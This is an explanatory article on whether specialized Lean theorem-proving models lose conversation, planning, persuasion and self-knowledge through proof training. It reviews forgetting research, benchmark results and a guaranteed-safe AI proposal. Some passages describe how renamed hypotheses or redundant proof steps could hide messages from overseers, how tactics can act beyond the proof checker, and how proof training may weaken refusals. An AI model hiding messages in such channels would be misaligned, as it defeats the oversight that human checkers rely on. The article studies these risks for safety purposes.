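# Measuring the General Capabilities of Specialized Theorem-Proving Models

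## What prover models are and why their other abilities matter

A prover model is a language model trained mainly to write mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a program called a proof assistant can check every step. Nearly all current provers write for Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language.

These models have improved quickly. For some years the standard test was MiniF2F, a set of 488 problems from school competitions and university courses. The best systems now routinely solve over 99% of them, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and several universities. The paper presents a much harder collection of research problems.

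Such scores measure how many theorems a prover can prove, but not what else it can do. Many provers began as general-purpose models that could chat, make plans, argue a case and describe themselves. It isn't obvious whether heavy training on proofs removes those abilities, leaves them intact, or only stops them from showing. The answer matters for safety because part of a specialized prover's appeal is the hope that people can use its work without having to trust it.

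### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by decide
```

The part before `:=` is the statement and the part after it is the proof. `decide` is a tactic, a small program that tries to build a proof. It calculates whether the statement is true and, if so, turns the calculation into a proof. If the statement were `1 ≠ 1`, the calculation would come out false, so `decide` would fail and Lean would report an error instead of accepting the theorem.

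Longer proofs work the same way with more steps. Lean keeps a list of goals still to prove and facts already available, and each tactic changes that list until no goals remain. The tactics produce a full formal proof, which Lean passes to its kernel. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Tactics can be unreliable, but the survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that acceptance depends on the kernel's check of what the tactics produced.

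This is why it doesn't matter who wrote a proof. If someone claims to have factored a large number, anyone can check by multiplying the factors, whether they came from an expert or a lucky guess. A proof in Lean can be checked in a similar way. Doubters also don't have to rely on a single checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a second complete one, which runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

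In practice, checking a proof in Lean still requires some trust. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends stronger checks for them. A user can list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes any gap filled with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts provisionally. For high-stakes cases, the user can write the statement in a trusted environment and run a tool called comparator. It builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, then replays the proof through the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that it proves the user's statement. The user still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator and its sandbox, and having written the right statement.

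Two of these worries have already come up in ordinary research. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, found that Lean REPL, a program that lets other software interact with Lean, had accepted invalid proofs. They corrected the fault and verified all of their prover's proofs separately. Wrong statements are much more common. Contributors to the *Formal Conjectures* collection have corrected 291 formal statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. An audit of a fixed set of 100 problems found 14 such mismatches, though only 3 made the claim weaker than intended.

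### Guaranteed-safe AI, and what the check leaves out

People in AI safety care about provers partly because of guaranteed-safe AI, a proposal that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They think it plausible that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as the critical infrastructure that engineers already hold to strict standards. They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence that a system is safe. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification within the model.

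Those certificates would presumably be long for a complicated system, and a prover is an obvious candidate to write them. An operator could take a proof from a model that nobody understands, run it through the kernel, and rely on the result. If this worked, the prover's other abilities would hardly matter.

The kernel checks only a prover's proofs, but provers also produce a good deal of other output. The model in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reasons in ordinary language between its calls to Lean, searches Mathlib, and writes and runs Python programs. If an engineer relies on that reasoning to loosen a specification, the kernel will check the proof of the looser specification but not whether loosening it was right. Similarly, if a model translates an informal requirement into the wrong formal statement, the kernel will still accept a correct proof of that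 statement.

The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean tactics can also perform arbitrary actions on the computer that runs them, which is why comparator needs a sandbox. A valid proof can also contain material that doesn't affect its validity. During training, Kripner and Straka randomly rename the hypotheses in their prover's proofs without changing what the proofs mean. They also remove redundant steps, and in one representative run they could shorten 59% of the proofs that had more than one step. Names and redundant steps could therefore, in principle, carry a message to a reader or another program.

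None of this is evidence that any existing prover misuses these channels. They matter more if a model can still plan and persuade than if it can only propose proof steps, so an operator who wants to run a prover with light supervision needs to know which kind it is.

### How developers train a prover

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. Most teams that build provers skip this step and take a finished general model. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, started from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a general model from Alibaba. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes a prover built from the 72-billion-parameter version of the older Qwen2.5. Pretraining takes much of the computation. Kripner and Straka estimate that it took about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic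 operations for the Qwen2.5 models behind another family of provers, roughly a thousand times what their own small prover needed from start to finish.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained further to imitate given examples. Lin and colleagues first ran an earlier prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, on a large set of formal statements and trained Qwen3 on the resulting proofs. They then added repair examples, in which the model is given a failed proof and Lean's error messages and must correct the proof.

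After that, the model can generate its own training data. It attempts to prove many statements, Lean rejects the failed proofs, and the accepted ones, with the reasoning that led to them, become training examples for the next round. Researchers call this expert iteration. It only helps if the problems are neither trivial nor hopeless, so Lin and colleagues created problems of suitable difficulty. When an attempt failed, they turned its unsolved goals into smaller problems. They also used Qwen3-32B to write easier variants of unsolved problems and harder variants of solved ones.

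The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model again makes its own attempts, but now the training algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* the reward for the main prover is 1 if Lean verifies the finished proof and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model's English is clear, polite or true. During this stage the model's success rate on its training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%.

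Two details of Lin and colleagues' recipe matter for anyone interested in general abilities. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty (the KL term) that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one it started from. Lin and colleagues left the penalty out to encourage exploration, so nothing in the objective held the model close to its starting point. But after the main training stages they also averaged the new model's parameters with those of the base model:

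θ<sub>final</sub> = (1 − α) θ<sub>0</sub> + α θ

Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the base model's parameters, θ is the trained model's, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The closer α is to 0, the closer the mixed model is to the base model. They mixed the two to make the prover's attempts more varied. Mixing plausibly also protects some general ability, but they evaluated it only on mathematical benchmarks, so their results don't establish whether it does.

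### Where a prover's general ability comes from

Provers differ in how much general ability they could lose in specialized training. Goedel-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose largest version has 671 billion parameters, had plenty because they were built from general models. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes how its developers made the first training examples. They had the general model DeepSeek-V3 break hard problems into subgoals, then combined formal proofs of those subgoals with DeepSeek-V3's step-by-step reasoning. The specialized training data therefore included the general model's prose. The starting model is a natural baseline for provers like these. For example, a tester can give the same questions to Qwen3-32B and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and compare the answers.

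Other developers train a network for proof from scratch. Kripner and Straka trained theirs on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib, and then on proofs it had found itself. They modelled the search on AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, trained AlphaProof on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. According to their supplement, they pretrained its network, which is small by current standards at 3 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic that a human author used there. Outputs during fine-tuning were at most 64 tokens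 long, which is enough for a tactic but not for much of a conversation. A before-and-after comparison makes little sense for networks like these because they didn't start as chat models.

Other systems keep the prover narrow and pair it with a general model. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice et al., 2025) combines a general reasoning model, a prover, a Lean verifier and a search engine for theorems. The prover gets four attempts at a problem. If they all fail, the general model looks up useful theorems, writes an informal proof, and turns it into a Lean outline whose gaps are marked `sorry`. Each gap becomes a separate subproblem, which goes to the prover first. If the prover fails again, the general model checks that the subproblem is true, tries a short proof and, if that fails, splits the subproblem further.

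Dividing the work between a prover and a general model solved more problems than using either alone. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 74.6% of the MiniF2F test problems in four tries by itself, and 99.2% inside Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model. Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself solved 49.1%, with 16,384 tries per problem. Varambally and colleagues justify the design partly by citing earlier findings that provers are brittle at language-heavy tasks, such as correcting errors or using existing theorems. These findings are consistent with proof training eroding general abilities, but a prover could also struggle with such tasks because it never practised them in that format.

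The leading systems of 2026 mostly resemble Hilbert. AlphaProof Nexus runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Lean and calls AlphaProof on subgoals. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus has resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines a fine-tuned proof-search model with an informal reasoning pipeline. *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes a prover that works with a natural-language model and a third model that translates between the two. That system solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

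Unlike the other systems, Numina-Lean-Agent involves no special training for proof. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes it as Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with Lean tools attached and Gemini available to draft informal solutions. Proof training therefore can't have weakened the underlying model's ability to hold a conversation.

*Formal Conjectures* shows how much general models have improved. It reports how a range of systems performed on 100 formal statements, half of them research results with known informal proofs and most of the rest simpler supporting facts.

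| Model or system | Proved in a single reply, no tools | Proved with Lean tools or search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro alone) | 66.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| AlphaProof | not applicable | 48.7% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | not reported | 38.0% |

Leanstral 1.5, from the French company Mistral, is an open-weight model for Lean that uses only 6 billion parameters at a time. General models with Lean tools now prove more of these statements than either specialized model does by itself, though the comparison is rough because the systems differ a lot in size and computing budget. If that result holds up, low cost, open weights and perhaps narrowness are stronger reasons to use a specialized prover than its proving power. Whether such a prover is actually narrow needs to be tested.

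### Four abilities outside proof

Four abilities matter most here, and proof training targets none of them. They can be called off-domain capabilities.

Conversation is the ability to follow instructions and answer questions in ordinary language, and to keep track of what has come up over several turns. It's the easiest of the four abilities to notice, and the other three are hard to test unless a model has some of it.

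Planning means choosing and ordering steps towards a goal under constraints, and revising them when something goes wrong. It overlaps with theorem proving, since a prover already plans when it splits a theorem into lemmas or decides when to search a library and when to run a program. The off-domain question is whether it can also plan for goals other than proving a theorem, such as organizing a project or completing a sequence of tasks on a computer.

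Persuasion is the ability to change what a person believes or decides through text, whether with a clear and correct explanation or a misleading one.

Self-knowledge is a model's ability to say accurately that it is an AI model, how its developers trained it, what it can and can't do, and whether its present situation looks like a test. Some of this is ordinary factual knowledge about the model, but other parts, like predicting whether it will solve a given problem, have to match its real behaviour.

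### What a test result belongs to

If a tester greets a prover and it replies with a Lean theorem, it may be unable to chat, or it may be able to chat but have a very strong habit of answering everything in Lean. A model's capability is what it can do, and its disposition is what it tends to do. A single reply shows disposition directly, but it shows capability only when the reply is good.

Even within mathematics, a prover's behavior on one set of problems may not show what it can do. During its reinforcement learning, *Seed-Prover 1.5* made fewer than three library searches per attempt on average. It made one or two on problems from the Putnam competition and about ten on a set of graduate-level algebra problems. Someone who saw it work only on the Putnam problems might have concluded that it could barely use the search tool.

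Late in the training of Goedel-Prover-V2, Lin and colleagues saw the success rate of a single attempt rise while the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell. The model had come to rely on the approaches it used most, and some proofs that it used to find occasionally no longer appeared in 32 attempts. Those proofs might have been lost entirely or just become rarer. The same uncertainty applies to conversation and planning, where some researchers suspect that abilities that seem lost are latent, meaning that the right prompt or a little more training would bring them back.

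A result also depends on how much of the system the tester includes. The system is the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training, plus the prompts, tools, search programs, other models, and number of attempts allowed. The full system in *Seed-Prover 1.5* solves 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of 660 past Putnam problems. Its prover solves 54% when run without the other two models and on a smaller budget.

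The gap can be wider still for off-domain abilities. Any fluency Hilbert has in English comes mostly from Gemini, so a conversation test of the whole system would reveal very little about the prover inside it. Testing the whole system can just as easily miss abilities the prover does have. If an operator wraps a prover in software that passes on only checked proofs, the resulting system can't persuade anyone of anything, but the weights are unchanged. The operator can remove that software, and once developers publish the weights, other people can put them to new uses, as Varambally and colleagues did when they built two published provers into Hilbert. For an open-weight prover, then, the weights are the thing to test. If a company keeps its weights private and offers only a service, the service needs testing as well, since that is what users can reach.

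## The view that proof training removes general abilities

If proof training removed most of a model's earlier abilities, a specialized prover would be much easier to trust. Several groups that build theorem-proving systems, or tests for them, have argued that provers lose general abilities. They see the loss as a defect, and none of them presents it as good news for safety. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, argue that current training degrades a prover's mathematical reasoning, and they propose leaving the reasoning to a separate general model. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2025), in *Ax-Prover*, write that training narrows provers until they can't use external tools or collaborate with people. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Verification*, think that provers have become worse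 at following complicated instructions. They attribute this to "tactical overfitting", in which a model trained on so many proof steps treats every task as a goal to close with a tactic.

These claims cover reasoning, tool use and instruction following, but not persuasion or self-knowledge. An argument about all four off-domain abilities has to start from how neural networks learn.

### How learning one task damages another

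A language model uses many of the same weights to chat, write code and prove theorems, so changing them to improve one skill can make another worse. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

Even a toy network with two weights can lose its ability to chat when trained only on proofs. Suppose the network chats well when w<sub>1</sub> = 1 and proves well when w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> = 3. It starts with w<sub>1</sub> = 1 and w<sub>2</sub> = 0, so it can chat but not prove. Training on proofs alone raises both weights equally, because they contribute equally to the sum, and ends at w<sub>1</sub> = 2 and w<sub>2</sub> = 1. The network now proves perfectly but chats badly. The weights w<sub>1</sub> = 1 and w<sub>2</sub> = 2 would have given it both skills, but the proof examples don't favor them over other weights that sum to 3. Including a few chat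 examples in the training data would have brought w<sub>1</sub> back to 1.

Real networks have billions of weights, but similar arithmetic applies. Let g<sub>chat</sub> and g<sub>proof</sub> be the gradients of the two tasks, which point in the direction that increases each task's error fastest. A small training step on proofs moves the weights by −η g<sub>proof</sub>, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, this changes the error on chat by

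ΔL<sub>chat</sub> ≈ −η g<sub>chat</sub> · g<sub>proof</sub>

If the gradients point in similar directions, chat improves along with proof. If they point in opposing directions, chat gets worse. In a model that has already finished its chat training, g<sub>chat</sub> is close to zero and the next term of the approximation takes over:

ΔL<sub>chat</sub> ≈ ½ Δθ<sup>T</sup> H Δθ

Here Δθ is the total change in the weights, and the matrix H describes how sharply the chat error curves in each direction. The damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move, and it is worst when they move in directions where the chat error curves most sharply.

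Research on language models roughly fits this picture. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found a direct link between forgetting and how sharply the error surface curves, and reduced forgetting with a training method that seeks flatter regions. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analysed a simplified mathematical model of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate tokens to one another. The results suggest that forgetting can set in abruptly once the change to the weights passes a certain size, and that the network's depth also matters.

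On this account, provers should lose much of their general ability. Their training is long, and Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics before its reinforcement learning began. The reinforcement learning rewarded only proofs and had no penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

Liang and colleagues think the reward itself also does damage. A model rewarded only for verified proofs gains nothing by explaining a good idea, and it may do better by splitting a goal into trivial pieces and running automatic tactics on them. They describe three attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to find all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. In one attempt, the prover substituted dozens of values into the equation and ran simplification tactics on all the results. In another,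 it asserted the form of the answer without showing why the function had to be linear. The general model in their system first worked out that the function was almost additive, then derived the linear form from that. The prover's attempts show poor mathematical style, but they don't establish that it reasoned any better before its proof training.

### What fine-tuning experiments found

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) measured forgetting in models given further rounds of instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and good responses. Forgetting occurred across the models studied, affected domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and was more severe in larger models. BLOOMZ, which has the decoder-only design of most current chat models, forgot less than mT0, which has a separate encoder. General instruction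 tuning appeared to reduce forgetting.

If the trend with size continued, it would be worrying for large provers, but the study didn't test models as large as 70 billion parameters. The study also suggests that the trend might not continue, because a larger model may need smaller changes to its weights to fit a new task.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared two ways of training a model further. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. These are some of the scores for abilities the models had before, where higher means less forgetting:

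| Further training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Instruction tuning on code | 0.414 | 0.509 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Instruction tuning on mathematics | 0.559 | 0.567 |

Training on code caused more forgetting than training on mathematics, and instruction tuning caused more than continued pretraining. Forgetting also tended to get worse as training went on. Continued pretraining on OpenWebMath, a mathematical dataset made up mostly of English sentences, caused the least forgetting.

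This suggests that a prover trained on bare Lean code should forget a lot. Lean proofs look more like programs than like web pages about mathematics, and developers train provers on them for a long time as tasks and answers, which was the more damaging format. A prover trained on examples with long stretches of English reasoning before each proof, as many recent provers were, should forget less.

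Later work suggests that LoRA reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, so its advantage doesn't come only from learning less. At large learning rates, however, some LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still caused a substantial drop on earlier tasks. A penalty on changes to the weights that matter most for those tasks, which is roughly what H measures, reduced that drop by about 4 percentage points. Stronger penalties preserved more, but the model then learned less of the new task or learned it more slowly.

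All of this makes it likely that provers forget some general abilities, but it doesn't establish how much they forget or which abilities they lose first. Prover developers have published little about either question.

### What prover developers report

Breen and colleagues say in their introduction that provers can't use tools or collaborate, but they didn't test this. They instead compared performance on new kinds of formal mathematics. Their system, Ax-Prover, gives the general model Claude Sonnet 4 a set of Lean tools and calls it up to 200 times per problem. Ax-Prover solved 64% of a set of abstract algebra problems, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 24% and Kimina-Prover 13%. On theorems from quantum mechanics, the scores were 96%, 61% and 57%.

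Breen and colleagues conclude that the provers are over-specialized. But Claude Sonnet 4 without the tools did worse than both provers, with 8% in algebra and 40% in quantum mechanics. Each prover had to write its whole proof in one go, while Ax-Prover could check its work and revise it. The gap between Ax-Prover and the provers mostly shows how much the tools help. Being unable to use tools would be a serious handicap, but these results don't establish that the provers can't use them.

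Varambally and colleagues support Hilbert's design by citing Liang and colleagues' finding that provers are brittle at language-heavy tasks, so the citation isn't a second piece of evidence. Liang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 a list of lemmas it had already proved and asked it to use them to prove a harder theorem. It often started from scratch without using them, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used them well. Liang and colleagues themselves suspect a lack of practice, since the prover's training data probably rarely required this kind of work.

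For Goedel-Prover-V2, Lin and colleagues reported scores only on proofs in Lean, including a new set of 360 olympiad problems, and no off-domain score.

Forgetting gets more attention in the 2026 releases, though sometimes in a narrow sense. *OptProver* (2026) describes a prover specialized in optimization and includes a check for catastrophic forgetting. The model did about as well as its base model on MiniF2F and better on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, where it solved 49 to the base model's 42 with 32 attempts at each problem. Because both benchmarks use Lean, the check shows that learning one branch of formal mathematics didn't harm the others, but it doesn't measure abilities outside formal mathematics.

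Yang and colleagues come closer with AMBER, a benchmark of 200 problems in applied mathematics. Many of these ask the model to construct something, such as a formula for the solution or the update rule of an algorithm, and then prove that it is correct. According to Yang and colleagues, provers often skipped the construction or attempted it with proof tactics. This would be a failure to follow instructions, but it hardly shows in the scores. With 16 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover each solved 8 of the 200, while three general models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) solved 9, 12 and 12. None of the general models is the starting model of either prover, and a difference of one to four problems between unrelated models is weak evidence that proof training removed any abilities.

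*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company Meituan, is the clearest exception among these releases. The developers evaluated the prover's informal reasoning and report that it performs comparably to LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a general reasoning model from the same family. As a precaution, they also mixed general data into the training, including data on conversation, coding, tool use, knowledge and safety, some of it taken from the general model's training data.

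This result counts against the idea that learning to prove theorems necessarily removes a model's other abilities. In the toy network, mixing in chat examples would have moved training towards weights that work for both tasks, and something similar may have happened here. But a developer who cares only about proofs has little reason to add chat examples, so we can't assume the result holds for provers trained on formal mathematics alone.

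### Losses that researchers have measured

The best evidence for the view comes from three papers that tested provers on tasks other than Lean proofs and also tested a starting model. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested function calling, which requires a model to write a correctly formatted request to a piece of software. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) used questions about advanced mathematics that don't require Lean. Liang and colleagues used ordinary competition problems.

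| Prover | Test | Starting model | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, after supervised fine-tuning | Function calling | 85.7% | 5.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, after reinforcement learning | Function calling | 85.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Choosing the relevant theorem or method | 53.1% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Short answers | 25.9% | 37.0% |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B version | MATH problems | 83.6% | 78.7% |
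| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B version | AIME 2024, one attempt | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B version | AIME 2024, 16 attempts | 46.7% | 40.9% |

The largest loss by far is in function calling. Chung and colleagues all helped build Goedel-Prover-V2, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. They used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which gives a model functions for weather, databases, file systems and the like. Qwen3-32B, the starting model, made the right call most of the time. After supervised fine-tuning on proofs, the prover succeeded on only 4% of the simplest tasks, and on less than 2% of those that required choosing among functions and making several calls at once. The failure extended to familiar software. When they gave the prover a search engine for Lean's own library and told it to search, none of its accepted proofs contained a theorem it had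 found that way.

The prover seems to improve on one part of the leaderboard, where none of the available functions suits the request and the right response is to make no call. It scored 95.8%, up from Qwen3's 80.0%. But a model that almost never calls a function will do well on this part whether or not it understands the request, so the score alone does not show that proof training improved the model's judgment.

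Chung and colleagues also tried to recover both skills by blending the weights of the prover and Qwen3-32B, varying the mix in steps of 10%. As Qwen3's share grew, tool calling recovered but the proofs got worse, and no blend was strong at both. The similar averaging in Lin and colleagues' recipe evidently didn't protect tool use much either.

Function-calling scores can make the prover's loss of ability look larger than it is, because a call has to be correct in every detail. A model that picks the right function but answers in the wrong format scores zero. Chung and colleagues themselves believe that training suppressed the ability without destroying it, because 100 further training examples brought most of it back. The difference may not matter to an operator who uses the prover without further training, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what other people could do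 with the weights.

The results from Yuan and colleagues are more mixed. In one test, the model reads a problem and picks the most helpful theorem or method from a list. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 lost 20 percentage points on this test during supervised fine-tuning and recovered almost none of that loss during reinforcement learning. In the other test, the model has to work out an answer, such as the expected length of a random process, without writing a proof. The same model improved on this test during both stages. It was poor at this task to begin with, so practice with mathematical reasoning may have helped. The same training made the model worse at one kind of informal mathematics and better at another, which a general decline alone does not easily explain.

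Goedel-Prover-SFT, a predecessor of Goedel-Prover-V2, looks much more like the narrow prover that the view predicts. It answered only 4.9% of the short-answer questions correctly. Its multiple-choice score of 21.2% is about what guessing would achieve if each question had five options, as the example printed by Yuan and colleagues does. They also gave it hints in English that named the right theorem or method for a proof. The hints helped two general DeepSeek models but substantially reduced the number of theorems that Goedel-Prover-SFT proved, which suggests that it probably understood little of the English.

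But this doesn't happen to every model that learns to prove theorems. InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B proved 13.1% of the same problems, slightly more than Goedel-Prover-SFT's 10.6%, and scored 64.0% on the multiple-choice test. The two models have different histories, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it does show that a model can be about as good at these proofs and still be able to identify the relevant theorem.

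Liang and colleagues found real but modest losses. Kimina-Prover kept about 94% of its starting model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems with definite answers. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, its single-attempt score fell by 5.7 percentage points, which is fewer than two of the 30 problems. They also mention that the prover could still write good solutions in English when prompted appropriately.

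Their explanation is less well supported than their measurement. They blame reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, but they tested a distilled model, one trained to imitate a larger model's output. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

These results may mean that provers lose the most on tests that require output unlike what they were trained to produce, and the least on tests where they can reason their way to a mathematical answer. That would fit the very large loss in function calling and the small one on MATH. This is a guess based on a handful of models, and none of the tests measured conversation, persuasion or self-knowledge.

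### Forgetting does not select for danger

Even if provers forget a lot, they might not be safe, because the abilities they lose may not be the dangerous ones. In the equations above, the damage to an ability depends on how far the weights move and how sensitive the ability is to that movement, not on whether the ability could hurt anyone. For example, proof training might ruin a model's French without affecting its knowledge of computer security.

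The abilities that survive proof training could be the more worrying ones. Planning is the obvious candidate, because proof training exercises it. If planning for proofs and planning for other purposes rely on the same weights, the training might strengthen both. Persuasion has less in common with proof, so it might suffer more, but that needs testing before anyone relies on it.

General models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, and further training can weaken that behaviour like any other. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) studied customers' fine-tuning of models for their own purposes, which was by then possible with Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even harmless, commonly used datasets weakened the models' safety training, though less than malicious ones did. Proof training is harmless in the same sense, and it usually lasts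 much longer than a customer's fine-tuning.

The tests of function calling and mathematics don't measure whether proof training weakens a prover's refusals. Meituan's developers at least planned for the possibility, since they included safety in the general data they mixed into their prover's training. Developers who train on formal mathematics alone include nothing that would maintain refusals. In the worst case, their prover would keep most of its starting model's knowledge but stop refusing harmful requests.

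A defender of the view could reply that losing abilities at random is still better than losing none. A model that can't call functions can't send emails or run programs by itself, whatever it knows. This is a fair point about the prover as released, and the results from Chung and colleagues give it some support, but it is much weaker for open weights if a little extra training can undo the loss.

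Refusals are also easy to mismeasure in a prover that habitually answers in Lean. If a tester asks it for instructions to break into a computer network and gets a theorem, a tester who counts only harmful answers will score the response as a success, though the prover hasn't refused anything. The same model might comply if a prompt got it to answer in English, which Liang and colleagues managed for mathematics problems. A tester has to get the model to answer in English before drawing any conclusion about refusals.

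## The view that general abilities survive proof training

Chung et al. and Yuan et al. each tested a prover after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, its two main training stages. Both provers had their large losses during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning caused no further loss.

If reinforcement learning is this gentle, a prover that learns mainly from its own attempts might keep most of what its starting model could do. Several research groups have found something similar in general models trained on informal mathematics and other narrow tasks. They didn't train their models to write Lean, so it's unclear how far their results apply to provers.

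### Mathematics training and other skills

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics. They tested each on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks (programming, graduate-level science, planning and health exams), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following instructions.

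For each group of tests g, they averaged the relative change in score between a model and the base model it came from:

ΔR<sub>g</sub> = (1/n<sub>g</sub>) Σ<sub>b</sub> (R<sub>b</sub><sup>model</sup> − R<sub>b</sub><sup>base</sup>) / R<sub>b</sub><sup>base</sup>

Here n<sub>g</sub> is the number of tests in the group and R<sub>b</sub> is the score on test b. Dividing by the same quantity for mathematics gives what they call the transferability index:

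TI<sub>g</sub> = 100 × ΔR<sub>g</sub> / ΔR<sub>math</sub>

If a model's scores rise by 50% on average in mathematics and by 10% on the non-reasoning tests, its index for those tests is 20. A negative index means the model got worse at those tests while improving at mathematics.

All nine supervised models in the main comparison had a negative index on the non-reasoning tests, ranging from −3.1 to −166.3. Four of the five models trained with reinforcement learning had a positive index, and the fifth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had a slightly negative one of −6.8.

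These models also differed in size, training data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and they kept only those with the right answer. They did this once with Qwen3-32B's long "thinking" mode switched on and once with it off. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was correct. These are the scores in percent:

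| Test | Base model | Supervised, thinking | Supervised, no thinking | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
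| HeadQA (health exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The supervised model with thinking learned mathematics almost as well as the reinforcement model, but it became much worse at following instructions and almost unable to spot invented facts. The reinforcement model beat the base model on every test. Taken at face value, this result counts against the hope that training a model on mathematics will make it narrow.

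It's less clear that the reinforcement model improved outside mathematics. Its index on the non-reasoning tests is 29.3, but nearly 90% of that comes from CoQA, and without CoQA the index would be about 5. The base model scored only 10% on CoQA, so a rise of 18 points counts as a gain of 182%.

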